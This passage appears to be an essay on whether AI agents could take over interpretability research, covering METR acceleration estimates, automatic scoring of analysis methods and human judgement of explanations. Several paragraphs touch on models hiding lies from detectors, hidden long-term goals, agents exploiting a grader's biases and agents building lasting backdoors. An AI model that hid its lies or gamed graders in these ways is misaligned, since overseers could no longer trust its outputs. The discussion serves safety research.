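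The table leaves out bad units that pass the test by chance and the time people may need to check each result. If 5% of bad units pass, about 5% of the units accepted from careful proposals would be bad, compared with 31% of those from quick proposals. If checking took three days per test, careful proposals would again be faster, at 49 days against 56. The case for quick proposals is therefore weak if review is the bottleneck, as Tan believes.

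A new kind of unit may also fail its first test for reasons mostly unrelated to the unit itself. Bushnaq and colleagues tried two methods before they had one that could divide a language model's weights into parameter components. Anyone who gave up after a quick test of the first method would have rejected parameter components too early.

### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

People may not have to supply units for long if AI research is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

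The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On an index that combines many benchmarks, METR found that progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

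Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

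*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. An agent that could lead research could presumably also propose units of analysis. This extrapolation is weak evidence for a particular date, but recent forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

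METR's older measure, which rates tasks by how long they take people, gives another way to estimate how long this might take. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Suppose agents could already do tasks that take a person 40 hours, and inventing and checking a new kind of unit takes a person 1,000 hours. The second task is 25 times as long, so agents would reach it after about 4.6 doublings, or 19 months. This calculation is weak because a long task made of checkable steps may be very different from one where nobody can tell whether the work is on track.

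### A score that doesn't name the unit

That weak point would matter less if researchers could score interpretability methods automatically. The score would have to leave the choice of unit open, unlike Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which is built so that the right answers are features.

One way to do this relies on prediction. If a method shows how a network works, it should make the network's behavior cheaper to predict. The search could go like this:

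1. People collect a few dozen kinds of questions about a model's behavior that are expensive to answer by running the model, but whose answers software can check. One example is which of 1,000 training examples would improve the model most. Another is how well the model would do with the best possible prompt.
2. They show some of the questions to a research agent and hold back the rest.
3. The research agent invents a method for analyzing networks. Software runs it on the model once, before choosing a question. The result could be a dictionary of features, a set of parameter components or something that nobody has a name for.
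4. A second agent answers the held-back questions twice, once with the analysis and once without.
5. Software scores the method by how much the analysis improved the answers and how much computing it saved. The computing used for the analysis in step 3 doesn't count, because one analysis serves every question.
6. The research agent revises its method and tries again. At the end, a final set of unused questions shows whether the improvement was real.

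Suppose the second agent gets 60% of the answers right in 100 hours of computing without the analysis, and 70% right in 40 hours with it. The method's score is then a gain of 10 percentage points and a saving of 60 hours. If an analysis based on manifolds scored higher than one based on neurons, that would be evidence on the comparison question, and the research agent would not have needed a person to suggest manifolds.

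This version needs a wide range of questions, so that a trick that works on one kind won't help with the others. A second version instead penalizes long explanations, by adding an explanation's length to the amount of behavior it fails to predict, both measured in bits. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to record what a model does on some texts. A list of features might take 300 bits to write down and leave 200 bits unpredicted, for a total of 500. A curve might take 100 bits and leave 250, for a total of 350, so it would be the better explanation. Memorizing everything the model did would leave nothing unpredicted but take 1,000 bits, which is no better than having no explanation.

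With a formula like this, researchers might need only the one behavior they cared about. But they would first have to agree on how to measure the length of very different kinds of explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues had no general measure of simplicity even for parts of a single kind. The version with many questions avoids this theoretical problem, but someone still has to decide how many hours of computing one percentage point of accuracy is worth.

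Either version could produce a winner that explains very little. An agent might build a separate small predictor for each type of question, which would forecast the model's behavior without dividing the model into meaningful parts. Or a better way of searching prompts might beat every method that uses the network's internals. Short questions also give an agent little reason to find what drives a model's behavior over weeks, such as a hidden long-term goal. Researchers could add questions about such behavior only if software could check the answers. If a language model graded them instead, the agents might learn to exploit its biases.

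If this approach worked, people could stop proposing units, but they would still have to choose the questions. They would also need a lot of computing power, because each new method has to run on a whole network before anyone can score it.

### Tasks that software can't check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes the shadow evaluations, in which experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

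METR's latest tests suggest the same. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models, which by then included more open-ended tasks. In one task, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

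Designing an evaluation resembles setting the criterion for a unit of analysis, because both require someone to decide what result would be worth knowing. The evaluation task is therefore more relevant here than a coding benchmark. But the task covered only public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones.

A plausible cause of the gap is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when software can tell which attempts succeeded. If AI could reliably judge open-ended research, developers could train on those judgments too, and the gap might close quickly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues consider this possibility in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The AI reviewers in their study mostly agreed with the experts, but both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything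 would have looked just as reliable.

The same study shows how hard it is to forecast what agents will be able to do. Before the runs, the team surveyed 12 of its collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents overcame every obstacle except one. The collaborators were better at predicting the agents' weaknesses, and 10 of the 12 expected them to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't.

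It may also be unclear what to ask the agents to find. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field needs a clearer ontology of computation in neural networks. The essay began with the idea that circuits compete during training somewhat as organisms do, with some surviving and others disappearing. CarolusRenniusVitellius at first thought this idea was basically right and only needed a definition of where one circuit ends and the next begins. But those boundaries turned out to be the main source of confusion, because the theory makes very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment.

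A circuit that detects car fronts needs other neurons to detect windows. If those neurons are part of the circuit, training that changes them changes the circuit, but if they are part of its environment, the same training changes only the circuit's surroundings. An experiment can measure what happened to the neurons, but it can't determine whether to count them as part of the circuit.

This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it applies to people as much as to agents. The essay suggests working backwards, by looking for parts of a network that training selects together and treating those as candidate circuits. An agent could try this on saved copies of a network, much as Cammarata followed the growth of individual neurons. It could also write several definitions of a circuit and find where their predictions differ. People have an advantage here only if they are better at noticing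 that a concept is confused, but they took six years to reconsider InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron.

### Whether ideas are the bottleneck

Human ideas limit progress only if people propose too few to keep the agents busy. In other sciences, the shortage seems to be in testing rather than ideas. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, puts the share with a growing backlog at nearly half and describes the problem as a gap between what scientists can predict and what they can validate.

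This result may not carry over to interpretability. Many sciences depend on physical experiments, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is not helping scientists as much in the lab. Interpretability researchers do all their experiments on computers, so agents could get through a backlog of tests that would take a biologist years. The survey also found that scientists want more help verifying AI's output, which probably applies more directly to interpretability. Agents can run thousands of neuron experiments overnight, but people or software still have to check the results for misread measurements and code that never ran.

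A lab could also have a million hypotheses that all use the same unit. "This neuron detects Colorado" and "this neuron detects tornadoes" are different hypotheses, but both treat the neuron as the unit. Interpretability currently has several rival units and very few experiments that compare them, so a lack of new units is probably not holding the field back this year. That could change if agents ran the comparisons and every existing unit failed.

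Scientists already use AI to help come up with ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When the scientists were exploring directions, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. But scientists might choose to supply their own questions out of habit or because they enjoy it, even if the AI's would be as good.

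AI may also tend not to propose that an expected effect is absent. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that AI models rarely did so in a study where scientists rated hypotheses about their own papers for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. In interpretability, some of the most useful proposals have been of this kind. For example, Cammarata proposed that nothing in InceptionV1 reads "car" from a combination of dog neurons. Agents could probably produce more such proposals if asked, but someone would first need to realize that they were missing.

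### Practical goals and full understanding

How long people have to supply units also depends on what they want from interpretability. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind want to solve specific problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, especially those where knowledge of a model's internals gives them an advantage over other researchers. If the problem is detecting lies, for example, they can plant lies in a test model and count how many a method catches. Agents could then try neurons, features, manifolds or something new and keep whichever caught the most, without anyone having to decide beforehand which unit was right.

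In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that researchers should aim to understand networks fully, because this would make it easier to find out what a model is doing when several explanations fit its behavior. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by having a program print messages as it runs, which reveals a little at a time and can mislead. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which shows at once how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also expects this understanding to remain useful when future models look very different.

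Gao admits that nobody has a fully rigorous definition of full understanding, so he proposes measuring progress with a series of increasingly strict tests. One replaces a model's activations with activations simulated from the explanations, much as Tigges and colleagues did for single neurons, and checks whether the model still works as well. Another tests whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behavior by altering everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise.

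An agent can't learn much from a test on which every attempt scores zero, because no change looks better than any other. Someone has to choose an easier test, let researchers or agents improve their scores on it, and replace it when they find its flaws. Gao considers this normal for a healthy field, and his team has made progress this way. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a model completes the Mary-and-John sentences. Gao's team explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, but in models it trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

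Agents could also work on scores for full understanding, but people have to keep replacing those scores. Practical goals don't always have a good score either. Researchers can count the lies they planted in a test model, but not the ones a model has successfully hidden from them. A detector that catches every planted lie could still miss the hidden ones, and if developers train models to pass the detector, the models may learn to hide their lies better.

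A commenter on Gao's post doubts that people can fully understand AI systems, because the systems absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. A person who looked up only the relevant detail for each question would still need to be sure that nothing elsewhere in the network changed the answer. If the commenter is right, people could never finish checking the explanations themselves, even if agents found perfect units.

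### Three jobs that may end at different times

People currently invent the units, decide what counts as passing a test, and judge whether an explanation helps anyone understand the network. They may hand these jobs over to agents at different times.

Inventing units will probably be the first human task that agents take over, at least where a reliable score exists. An agent doesn't need great insight if it can try thousands of methods and measure each one. If progress on checkable tasks continues at close to METR's estimated rate, this could happen within a year or two. It could take much longer if scores like the ones above turn out to mostly reward methods that predict without explaining.

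Setting the criterion takes skill, and agents have some of it, though less than humans. METR's staff rejected the evaluations that models designed, but the agents that had to build lasting backdoors replaced a useless test with better ones. Setting the criterion also requires deciding what an explanation is for. A company that wants to delete one dangerous fact from a model and a regulator who wants to know whether the model deceives its users could reasonably prefer different units. An agent could advise both, but it would still need to know what they wanted.

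Understanding is the hardest part to hand over to agents, because whether people understand something is a fact about people. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when a model is wrong. In his example, a medical AI attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because it is common at the patient's age. The explanation reveals this assumption, and the doctor knows the patient belongs to a group where it doesn't hold. An explanation that predicted the AI's answers perfectly but never mentioned the assumption would not have helped her.

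Another of Barez's examples shows how much this depends on the expert. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the AI diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation shows that the AI gave the flight too little weight, which Barez says led it to overlook jet lag. A doctor might instead think of a blood clot in the lung, a known danger after long flights that neither the diagnosis nor the explanation mentions. The explanation would still have helped by drawing the doctor's attention to the flight.

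Researchers can measure this kind of understanding without relying on anyone's impression. They can plant errors in a model, give groups of experts different explanations of it, and record how many errors each group finds and how long it takes. Agents could design and run most of the study and choose the unit each explanation uses. They would need people mainly as participants, for hours instead of years.

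Developers could also decide that people don't need to understand the explanations. An AI auditor might find planted faults well enough to justify using it, even if no person could understand its units. People would then have chosen to stop supplying the units, and they would have to trust the auditor about any kind of fault that nobody had thought to plant.
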